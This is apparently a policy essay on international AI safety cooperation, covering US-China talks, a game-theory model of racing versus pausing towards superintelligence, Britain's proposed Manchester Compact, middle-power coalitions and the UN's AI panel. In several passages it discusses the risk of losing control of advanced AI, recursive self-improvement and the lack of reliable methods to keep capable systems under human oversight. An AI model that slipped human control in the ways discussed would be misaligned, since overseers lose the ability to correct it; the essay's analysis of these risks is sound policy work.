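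Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's account does not mention such an agreement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Neither Bessent's remarks nor Xinhua's account reported a November round of the dialogue. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

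None of this commits money, researchers or models to joint work, but it weakens the argument that the two governments cannot discuss AI safety at all. Bessent's interest in testing methods could be a starting point for more practical cooperation.

### When restraint serves a state's own interest

Cooperation may not require goodwill. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to examine when a selfish state would stop racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at almost all economically relevant work. In the paper's model, two states, a Frontrunner and a Laggard, each choose once whether to race or pause.

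Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent risk of losing control of its system. Pausing removes that risk. Even if both states pause, one of them eventually wins. A state receives 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser is no worse off) to 1 (the winner takes everything). If either loses control, both suffer a loss of C.

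If its rival pauses, a state also does better to pause when

C ≥ (W ÷ r) × (1 − P) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) − 1

Here r is the 15 per cent risk, P is the state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and σ measures uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. In words, the catastrophe has to be bad enough to outweigh the extra chance of winning that comes from racing. The cost must be higher still before a state will pause while its rival races. For two equally capable states, the formulas in the paper give these thresholds:

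| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | C at which a state pauses if its rival pauses | C at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

With the values in the top row, both states race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause whatever the other does. In the wide range between those figures, each pauses if it expects the other to pause and otherwise races, so the result depends on trust. Diplomacy is most useful in this range.

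When one state is ahead, the two states behave differently. Suppose the Frontrunner has a 90 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. The Frontrunner will pause whatever the Laggard does once C reaches about 1, but the Laggard will keep racing until C reaches 3.7. If the United States is ahead, China's view of the danger affects the outcome more than America's does, which is a good reason to involve Chinese scientists in measuring it.

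The model gives both states the same cost C and treats it as a fact rather than a perception. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that governments act on the costs they perceive, but leave the effect of differing beliefs to future work. They argue informally that perceived costs are rising, citing evidence that includes a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, opinion polls, and the creation of government safety institutes. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and Britain, so it is weak evidence of opinion in Beijing.

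The 15 per cent risk is also a matter of opinion. If a state thought that racing carried a 5 per cent risk but gave it the same boost in speed, the threshold would rise from 1.6 to 6.8. Two governments that agreed on how terrible a catastrophe would be could therefore still disagree about whether to race or pause.

### Sharing research instead of stopping

Cooperation becomes much easier when the states share research and neither has to slow down. Suppose that a joint project found a method that cut the risk from racing from 15 to 10 per cent without delaying anyone. Two equal states with W and C both at 1 would not agree to a moratorium, because neither would think the danger great enough to justify one. But if both adopted the new method and kept racing, the expected payoff to each would rise from 0.275 to 0.35.

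Each state also gains when its rival uses the method. In this example, a state's own use adds 0.05 to its payoff and its rival's use adds 0.025. If C is 5 instead of 1, the figures are 0.15 and 0.125. The worse a state thinks a catastrophe would be, the closer it should come to caring as much about its rival's safety as about its own. An American government truly worried about losing control of AI should therefore want Chinese labs to have the best safety methods, even while trying to beat those labs.

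This supports sharing the methods with China, which a project could do by publishing them. It supports giving China a seat only if that would make Chinese labs more likely to use the methods. The example also assumes that the method doesn't slow development. If safer training were slower, each state would be tempted to skip it, and the two would be back in something like the original race.

### Theft, military use and delay

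Critics' most obvious worry about a joint project is theft. In April 2026 the White House accused China of stealing American labs' intellectual property on an industrial scale. Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026) linked the charge to American firms' suspicion that Chinese users had opened thousands of fake accounts to collect models' answers. Collecting answers requires only an ordinary account, but a laboratory that held the weights of leading models would be a far more valuable target.

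The usual reply is that joint work can be limited to topics that reveal little about anyone's models. Researchers could agree on how to design a test, how many times to run it and what counts as a serious incident. Each country would then run the tests on its own systems, sharing the method but not the models. Bessent's November proposal to exchange testing practices would fit this approach.

A joint team could also study Chinese open-weight models without exposing any secrets, because their weights are already public. It could test them for dangerous abilities, or look for safeguards that are harder to remove after release. More capable models exist, though, and the findings might not apply to them.

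Even testing can cause harm. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy names AI-enabled cyber incidents and biological misuse as dangers to both countries. These are sensible subjects for cooperation, but a good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may contain hints about how to make one, and a hacking test may expose weaknesses that a government wants to keep secret. The two countries could probably share procedures and danger thresholds in these areas, but not the test questions.

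Military use is harder to contain. A method that makes a model more reliable and obedient also makes it more useful to an army, and the Shenzhen understanding covers how armed forces use AI but does not cover what researchers may share. But if the Project published its findings, the Chinese military could read them whether or not China was a member. The objection therefore applies mainly to unpublished work, which is a reason to publish the research done jointly.

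Delay may be the most serious problem. The governments took four months after the Beijing agreement to hold a first session, and they held it as part of trade negotiations that a tariff dispute could interrupt. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the arguments over AI chips and export controls remained unsettled. Brookings lists chip controls and China's access to American models among the questions the dialogue has yet to address. If both governments had a veto over the Project, either could use it to win concessions in those disputes.

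Xiao replies that practical cooperation can continue alongside competition. China could also join from the start without having a veto. The United States and its partners could found the laboratory and, at the same time, open a separate programme with China on testing methods, with equal standing for both sides. If a trade dispute shut the programme down, the laboratory could carry on. Chinese scientists would help develop tests that their own labs might later use, which is most of the involvement that the argument about adoption requires. China might well refuse the offer as second-class membership, particularly if the laboratory's founders were the countries that restrict its access to chips.

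## The case for a coalition convened by Britain and other middle powers

Neither Washington nor Beijing is well placed to propose a separate testing programme with China, because each would probably suspect that the other's plan was meant to slow it down. A middle power might meet less suspicion. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see that they need to cooperate, and that Britain should help them do it. Hague (2026), a former British foreign secretary, quotes the advice of Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, to build "coalitions that work" on one issue at a time.

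### Facing the danger without being in the race

If a company lost control of a powerful model, or a terrorist used one to make a pathogen, people in Ottawa would be in as much danger as people in San Francisco. But Canada has no company likely to win the race to build the most powerful AI, so it loses little if safeguards slow that race down. Countries in this position should be keener on common safeguards than the two countries leading the race.

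A simplified version of the race that Roussel and colleagues modelled shows how far this reasoning holds. As in the earlier example, the United States and China are equally likely to win, a safe win is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to its rival, and every country loses 1 in a disaster. A new method again cuts the risk of losing control from 15 to 10 per cent, but this time it also slows development, so a country that adopts it alone reduces its chance of winning from 50 to 40 per cent.

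Two middle powers are watching. One is neutral and gets nothing whoever wins. The other is an American ally, which gets 0.5 from a safe American win and nothing from a Chinese one. The numbers are invented, but they give these expected payoffs:

| Who adopts the method | United States | Neutral middle power | American ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.275 | −0.15 | 0.0625 |
| The United States alone | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.05 |
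| Both rivals | 0.35 | −0.10 | 0.125 |

The United States will not adopt the method alone, because doing so would leave it worse off. The neutral country would still want the United States to adopt it alone, but the ally would not, because the ally would lose more from the reduced chance of an American victory than it would gain in safety. All three do best when both rivals adopt the method, so a middle-power convener would try to arrange that.

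Besides getting the United States and China to agree, a convener has to offer a way to check that they keep their promises, and both have to trust whoever does the checking. If the United States kept its promise and China secretly broke it, China's payoff would be 0.38, compared with 0.35 if both kept their promises. The United States has the same incentive to cheat.

Britain is much more like a US ally than a neutral country. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Burnham's first UN speech, in September, brought a UK-US partnership on AI defence as well as a push for global rules. A British government has good reasons to want China and the United States to accept the same safeguards, but fewer reasons to press Washington if Beijing refuses. Chinese officials can see this too, so they might accept Britain as the host of a negotiation but reject it as an inspector.

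Britain brought the United States and China together at its 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where both signed a declaration on AI safety. The declaration committed them to little, and later summits moved away from its concerns. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* concedes that the series may no longer do what its founders hoped, but argues that states that can help the major powers reach consensus still have a role. It suggests concentrating on security risks. That narrower agenda would suit a research project, because it leaves out many of the subjects on which governments disagree most.

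### Burnham's plan

Burnham took office in July 2026. Two months later, on the eve of the UN General Assembly, he told reporters that Britain was "uniquely positioned to play a leadership role on AI" because of its relationships with the EU, the United States and China. He said its expertise, including that of UK AISI, could make it an "honest broker". As Stanciuc reported, he also said he did not want to be a "doom-monger" and would assure President Trump that Britain would take a measured approach.

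In his speech to the Assembly, Burnham promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026), a Danish report, describes the goal as common global principles and standards that would secure transparency and access. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is pursuing this before passing a dedicated AI law of its own, despite pressure from Parliament.

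The plan acquired a name on 30 November, when Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He wants other governments to support a Manchester Compact with four guardrails, which EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists:

- people can intervene when AI goes wrong;
- developers disclose risks and report incidents;
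- somebody independent checks that systems are safe;
- safeguards prevent misuse.

The Compact is still a proposal. Its central principle, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), is that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Few governments would object to that. Negotiators will find it harder to decide who counts as independent, which incidents a company must report, and what happens to a company that refuses.

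Britain's first task in the G20 will be to win consensus on technical standards for developing advanced AI, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a POLITICO report. This seems the right place to start, since laboratories and companies can use a technical standard before governments ratify anything. UK AISI is due to put forward standards for discussion before the G20 leaders meet in Miami. PoliticsHome dates the summit to 14 to 15 December. Britain takes over the presidency that month and will hold it through 2027, a short time to negotiate with twenty other members.

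Burnham has also given the plan some support at home. He will chair a cabinet committee on AI, and EconoTimes reports that the latest Budget allocated £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. This adds to £200 million from the last Spending Review. The total and the description of the spending don't show how much will go to research that other countries could share.

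His government may not be united, though. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described ministers struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Burnham admitted that he had needed persuading to give AI its own cabinet minister, and said it was unthinkable how much more important the subject had become in his four months in office. Enikos reports that colleagues who knew more about technology mocked the remark in WhatsApp chats. Even if his interest is sincere, other governments may wonder whether it will last through the negotiations.

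Washington is also opposed. In September it persuaded every G20 member to endorse non-binding guidelines that discourage new AI regulators, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). Krasodomski's warning that Britain needs both the US and China on board applies to the Compact, because all four guardrails are rules for companies that are mostly American or Chinese.

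### The letter from UK AISI

Burnham told the MPs that he wanted that day to be the start of "a new conversation about AI", and read aloud from a letter he had received the day before from two directors of UK AISI (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). In the passage that Byrne (2026) transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, they warned that companies now use AI to build their next models and that evidence shows this is speeding up development. They called the eventual extent of this "highly uncertain". One possibility is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement.

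They were blunter about safety, writing that there are "no known methods" for making sure that a model consistently does what its developers intend, and "no reliable evidence" that current techniques can keep more capable systems safe. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quoted both passages. It also reported, from the letter's figures on automation, that OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares.

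A publicly funded AI testing institute benefits when ministers are worried about AI, so some caution about its claims is reasonable. But de Zoete and Burnikell were admitting a limit of their own profession. If nobody knows how to make a model reliably do what its developers intend, an independent examiner can find dangerous behaviour but cannot certify that there is none.

This creates a problem for the third guardrail, because governments could sign a promise of independent safety checks in 2027 before those checks exist. This gap is the best argument in the British plan for a shared research project, although none of the four guardrails provides for one. A laboratory that developed better tests would also make the Compact easier to enforce, and it could start work while diplomats were still negotiating definitions.

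### Canada, Paris and several conveners at once

Britain's most practical step towards joint research so far is with Canada. On 13 October the two governments renewed the 2024 partnership between UK AISI and the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says the countries will develop compatible security standards and share information, using the channels of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance for sensitive reports. They will also hold regular exchanges about frontier models' capabilities, emerging risks and how best to evaluate them.

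The announcement is more tentative about staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, the activities most like those of a common laboratory, which the two institutes will be "exploring". There is no mention of a shared budget, computing power or joint staff. Still, if two institutes can agree on how to run the same test and trust each other's results, a third can join more easily, so the partnership is a sensible way to find out whether a larger project would work.

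Five Eyes lets Britain and Canada discuss secrets from the first day, but its other members are the United States, Australia and New Zealand, so relying on it would leave out France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. In April Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, named Canada, France and Germany as middle powers that Britain would work with on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). A coalition that included France and Germany would need its own information-sharing arrangements.

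France has also brought governments and companies together. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

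The words "where appropriate" let a company decide when to accept a test, so the Call will change little on its own. More encouragingly, two of the leading American AI companies signed it even though their own government did not. A middle power that wants models for a safety laboratory could therefore ask the companies directly. They might not grant anything as valuable as access to weights, though, and the US government could probably stop them if they tried.

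This activity also shows how loosely the middle powers are organised. Carney signed the September call for mandatory testing, but Britain did not. Evan Solomon, a Canadian minister, had gathered like-minded ministers three days before the call's launch. The Netherlands, Canada, France and Britain have all promoted or hosted separate efforts within about three months. Some overlap is useful, since nobody knows which effort will succeed. But a small country has a limited number of diplomats and testers, and companies can choose to sign the least demanding text.

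### Gordon Brown and the banks

Burnham hopes to repeat what Gordon Brown did when Britain last chaired the G20. Brown brought leaders to London in April 2009, during the financial crisis, and helped win agreement on stronger financial regulation. The reforms that followed included the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, and Basel III, rules requiring banks to hold more capital against losses.

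The most important difference is that the dangerous institutions were spread across many countries. In November 2011 the Financial Stability Board published its first list of banks whose failure could threaten the whole financial system, naming 29 banks in 12 countries. Seventeen were European, including four British and four French banks, while eight were American and one was Chinese. When Brown's successors negotiated over bank capital, many of the governments were regulating their own companies, so each had something to offer in return for the others' restraint.

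Few companies develop frontier AI, and most of them are American or Chinese. France has Mistral, and Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American parent company. Britain can offer to regulate its own frontier labs only if it can regulate subsidiaries of foreign companies. Most other G20 members could not make even that offer.

Brown's task was also easier because the financial crisis had already begun. Banks had failed, voters were losing jobs, and the United States had hosted the first G20 leaders' summit on the crisis in November 2008, so he did not have to convince American politicians that something was wrong. AI has caused alarming incidents, but none with the political effect of a banking collapse. Chatham House (2026) considers coordination "close to impossible" under present conditions and recommends that states and companies prepare now to act together after an AI crisis.

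Finally, countries already had bank supervisors with the legal power to inspect the books, order changes and apply a capital rule once negotiators had agreed on it. Britain has no such power over AI models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of a statutory right to model access as one of ten gaps in British law. A British prime minister would be more persuasive in asking other countries to guarantee independent checks if Britain's own institute had the legal right to carry them out.

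The comparison is therefore a poor guide to whether the Compact will succeed. Its weakness matters less for a research project, because governments can contribute money and scientists without having a frontier lab at home. New institutions also tend to build on old ones. In Brown's example, the Financial Stability Board grew out of a smaller forum that finance ministries had founded in 1999. If middle powers set up a modest joint laboratory now, governments could enlarge it after a serious accident.

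### What the middle powers can bargain with

Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) makes building leverage the new British government's first priority, because middle powers have begun to doubt whether they can count on American technology. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* goes further, warning that Washington could cut Britain off from frontier AI at a few hours' notice. It counts technical talent, safety skills, a place in the supply chain and diplomatic weight among Britain's assets.

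A valuable asset gives its owner leverage only if the other side wants it and would have trouble getting it elsewhere, and if the owner can withhold it without suffering more than the other side does. The middle powers' assets vary a great deal in how well they meet these conditions.

Britain is skilled at testing AI models. In April, UK AISI showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, and Kendall said many countries then wanted to learn from the institute. Labs also benefit from its tests, because a respected outsider may find a flaw before criminals do. But labs can hire private testers or use the American government's, and UK AISI cannot test a closed model properly unless the developer cooperates. Its access has already been interrupted. Britain's testing skill gives others a good reason to want it in a project, but threatening to withhold testing would give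 it little leverage.

Market access is a stronger source of leverage, at least for the EU. Its AI Act allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover and to restrict a model's sale. An American company would be reluctant to give up several hundred million customers. Britain is outside the EU and has a much smaller market, so it would gain a lot by coordinating with Brussels. But a country that blocks a leading model also deprives its own firms and hospitals of it. A requirement to share test results would therefore be more believable than a ban, and a safety project could use the results.

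Middle powers could disrupt AI development most through the chip supply chain. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC, and South Korean firms make much of the specialised memory that AI chips need. No frontier lab could replace all of these quickly. But Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military protection, and would take an enormous risk by using chips to force American companies into a safety agreement. Britain's own leverage is modest, and its best-known chip designer, Arm, belongs mostly to the Japanese company SoftBank.

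The United States has organised much of the AI supply chain around itself. Its Pax Silica initiative, which covers minerals, chips, computing power and models, has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. According to Brookings, the EU joined in June 2026 after initial opposition from France. Brookings argues that countries tend to fall back on an American framework when they have not built a complementary one. Newcomers cannot change this quickly. Vietnam, for example, expects to take ten years to raise its share of chip assembly, packaging and testing services from 1 to 8 per cent (Bennett School, 2026).

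Middle powers have many AI researchers but cannot easily use them in bargaining. Researchers trained in London, Toronto or Paris can work for whoever pays them best, often an American lab, and a government cannot stop them. A well-equipped public laboratory might keep some of them at home. Talent is therefore more useful for running a safety project than for persuading others to join one.

The middle powers have the means to found a research project but probably not to impose rules on the two leading countries. They could pool money and testers, study open-weight models without anyone's permission, and ask companies that signed the Paris Call to supply closed ones. They would have to spend on this rather than on their own AI industries. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends "sovereign AI" strategies for adapting the technology to national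 interests, and considers options including specialising, aligning with a larger power and sharing sovereignty. A joint laboratory fits the last option well, but a finance minister may prefer to fund a company that creates jobs at home.

The other G20 members may be able to back a laboratory over American objections. When the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, they adopted a declaration despite its objections. SAIIA's *The UK Should Be the G20's Bridge Builder* treats this as a sign both of the Global South's confidence and of how fragile consensus has become. These members could not, however, make American companies hand over their models.

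## The case for worldwide membership through the United Nations

Even the G20 gives individual seats to only 19 countries. Barbados is not one of them, and it would have no part in founding a British-American laboratory, a US-China one or a coalition of middle powers, but other countries' AI will still affect it. At a summit in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed that a frontier lab should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She also wanted her government to have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a lab's models in an emergency, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

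People who want the United Nations to host international work on AI safety think countries in this position should help decide what the work is about.

### A say for everyone at risk

Supporters of worldwide membership start from consent. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres complained that most nations had had no say in decisions that would shape their futures. He warned that the concentration of computing power, data and talent would become more entrenched the longer nations waited. In Bridgetown, he added that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it (EconoTimes, *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He thinks the UN has the legitimacy to lead because no other body represents the whole world.

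This argument for worldwide membership is stronger for setting rules than for doing research, but a laboratory also chooses which dangers to study. If its staff only test whether a model refuses dangerous requests in English and Mandarin, they will learn little about how the model behaves in Amharic.

Supporters also expect countries to resist rules written without them. When the UN launched its AI dialogue in September 2025, China said that AI governance must not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In *Towards a Johannesburg declaration on AI governance*, Alden and Chan (2025) accept that small groups such as the G7 offer more concrete progress than the UN, but warn that such groups can provoke outsiders into setting up parallel organisations. They see China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization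 as a counterpart to the G7. Brookings reports that 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. China also has strategic reasons for building such a body, so the agreement is only modest evidence that exclusion caused the split.

Finally, states that joined late would find the research agenda already chosen, like state C in the earlier example. The founders would also have hired specialists and bought equipment to suit that agenda.

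### How the UN's two new bodies work

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both deal only with civilian AI.

The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and must publish a summary report every year, with shorter briefs when they see a need. The reports can inform policy but may not prescribe it. Because the Panel's mandate is to review research rather than carry out experiments, it resembles the Commission on Frontier AI that Ho and colleagues proposed much more than it does the AI Safety Project.

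The secretary-general holds an open call for members, considers governments' nominations and recommends a list to the Assembly, which appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees cannot serve, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. Newsday reported that three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the first Panel.

The membership is distributed very differently from the AI industry geographically. Eight members come from Africa and four from Latin America and the Caribbean. The United States and China have two each, although the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites estimates that the United States holds 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the Safety Project proposal, and the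 Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

The Dialogue is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society that lasts up to two days. Its co-chairs write a summary, and the co-chairs of the second meeting must also consult governments on shared priorities. Guterres told the first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, that 193 nations were taking part, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries had never before joined any discussion on AI. The second meeting will take place in New York in May 2027, and the Assembly has not yet provided for a third.

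The Panel presented a preliminary report in Geneva, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive one in 2027. The Panel's members, who come from 37 countries, agreed on a text without playing down extreme risks. The report warns that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. It also covers child abuse images, mental health, jobs and the environment. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence.

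### The American objection

The United States let the UN General Assembly adopt the Panel's founding resolution without a vote in August 2025. A month later Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In February 2026 the United States requested a recorded vote on the Panel's members and lost by 117 to 2. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records that only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Another 72 member states cast no vote.

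The American delegation called the Panel a "significant overreach" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the US mission, said the United States would not give up authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She also objected to the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the Panel's members. Later that month Kratsios said the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

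The United States has kept attending UN meetings on AI, though. A White House adviser spoke in Geneva about economic growth and AI adoption, and Washington planned to send a senior diplomat to Bridgetown. The US government is apparently willing to discuss AI at the UN, but since it objects even to a panel of unpaid literature reviewers, it is unlikely to fund a UN laboratory or ask its companies to supply models.

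### Guterres's one-year deadline

In Bridgetown, Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) describes the proposal as "globally inclusive". The framework would cover common approaches to testing, safety standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that could not otherwise implement these. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked the Security Council the next day for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying risks.

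The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had already said that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. In Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), he describes it as a tool countries could use to build their own safety systems. A non-binding framework makes a one-year deadline more realistic but weakens the promise of oversight, because an overseer without legal powers would depend on the goodwill of the companies it examined. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading.

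The framework has the same gap as the Manchester Compact. It calls for independent checks of advanced models, but its published elements do not include the shared research needed to develop those checks.

### What a focus on frontier safety leaves out

*AI Safety* (Deepak P, 2024), a paper from Queen's University Belfast, argued early on that the new enthusiasm for safety was too narrow. Governments and companies, it said, mostly had visible failures in mind, such as software that malfunctions or gets hacked. A hiring system that rejects people for reasons linked to race or gender also harms them, but if it doesn't have to explain its decisions, they may never find out, and its owner could still call it safe. Deepak P feared that the label would help companies make harmful products look respectable, including racist policing software and systems that hold down gig workers' pay.

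The paper does not discuss access to AI or the languages it works in, both of which have since become central complaints of lower-income countries. Its criticism also does not defeat the case for a safety laboratory, since research into how models reach their answers might help expose discrimination as well as deception.

Before the Geneva meeting, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, meaning the equipment, skills and institutions a country needs to use and check AI. Most other groups put safety first. In September 2025, Iraq spoke for the G77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, and asked for action on gaps in infrastructure and technical skills. Uruguay, speaking for the same bloc in February 2026, called for developing countries to have a fair part in shaping AI governance. China wanted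 the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and Iran said developing countries' voices must be heard.

Mottley's version of the argument is the hardest for safety researchers to dismiss. According to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), a Chinese report from the summit, she said that safety and inclusion are inseparable because a country that cannot understand or regulate AI cannot protect its people. A published safety test, for example, is of little use to a government that has nobody to run it. Figures that Gill cited from the World Bank's latest development report support her point. High-income countries had 500 teams for responding to incidents such as cyberattacks, while low-income countries had six.

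Researchers from poorer countries have made a similar point through the Panel, whose members include scientists from Uganda, Brazil and India. The Panel's report finds that most states depend on systems they cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local conditions. It also warns that, without investment in skills and institutions, AI could displace workers and widen inequality. A later brief from the Panel found that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles.

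A safety laboratory could do a lot about language by testing whether safeguards that work in English also work in Yoruba or Quechua. This would benefit the founders too, because a criminal in London can use any language that gets past the safeguards. The laboratory could do much less about access and jobs, which require computers, training and investment on a scale that no research institute could provide. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the Bridgetown participants proposed regional pools of AI chips, paid for by governments, businesses and charities. Guterres has separately proposed a Global Fund for AI.

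The money spent on frontier safety would probably not have gone to these projects otherwise. But officials' attention is scarcer than money. If a small foreign ministry sends its only AI specialist to meetings about losing control of AI, that person cannot also be negotiating for computing power.

### Slow politics, secret models and small budgets

Governments agreed to create the Panel in September 2024, but its members did not take office until February 2026, almost 17 months later. They produced their preliminary report in less than five months. By comparison, the interim edition of the British-led International AI Safety Report came out about six months after governments commissioned the report. The UN's scientists can evidently work quickly once diplomats let them start, but diplomats would have far more to negotiate when setting up a laboratory.

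The selection of the Panel's members has already caused trouble. Ukraine abstained in the February vote because of the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions and helped manage a leading state-owned bank. Britain urged the Panel to publish its rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. A week after the preliminary report came out, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the report did not establish the Panel's independence.

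A body that reviews research can manage these problems. One badly chosen member out of 40 can argue for a misleading paragraph, but the other 39 can object. A laboratory that holds the weights of frontier models is much more vulnerable. If each member had a 2 per cent risk of a serious leak each year, as in the earlier illustration, a laboratory with 193 members would have about a 98 per cent chance of at least one leak a year. A UN laboratory could keep the weights from most of its members, but that would recreate the small group its supporters wanted to avoid.

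Lack of money is an equally serious obstacle. The founding resolution provides staff support for the Panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources", supplemented by voluntary donations. It gives neither body a right to examine companies' models. Alden and Chan call this sort of danger the "hollowness risk", meaning that new institutions exist but lack the resources to change anything.

Equal votes could also drive away the states most willing to pay. In the six-state example, A and B gain 3 from a project that costs 2.5. Suppose each state had one vote, and C, D, E and F used their majority to move half the budget to capacity-building. If the project then cut the risk by 5 per cent instead of 10, A and B would gain only 1.5. The other four would have to pay at least 1 of the 2.5, but would gain just over 0.2 from the lower risk, so they would go ahead only if they valued the capacity-building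 at nearly 0.8. They might well value it that highly, but poorer countries would find it hard to pay 40 per cent of the bill.

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, doubt that any central body suits a technology that changes so fast. They prefer many overlapping groups, so that one can fail without stopping the rest, and expect cooperation to be deepest among allies and spread outwards. The Paris Call offers some support for this view, as Gill counted 17 states behind it by 20 November, up from six at its launch. But signing a declaration takes little effort, and the network Kerry and colleagues propose would give small countries many more meetings to attend.

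### A broad panel beside a small laboratory

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad report every few years, with governments closely involved in the drafting, as they are at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Representatives of 195 governments approve that panel's summary line by line, and the whole process usually takes five to seven years. A separate group of independent scientists would publish a faster annual report on the risks of advanced AI alone. Possible hosts for this group included the Network of safety institutes, the International Science Council and the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The UN and the independent group could share advisers and hold joint events without merging.

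The UN chose a different design, in which the Panel reports every year and the scientists control the text. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a scientist-led UN process might dilute the content on AI risks and still fail to win governments' support. The preliminary report is blunt enough to dispel the first worry. The second seems better founded, because no government approved the findings and each remains free to ignore them.

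Both proposed reports would assess existing research, but the same division of work could suit a laboratory. The Panel would tell every country what scientists know about AI's dangers, and a small group of states would run the experiments that require secret models. This would solve most of the security problem, and the United States could join the laboratory without accepting UN control.

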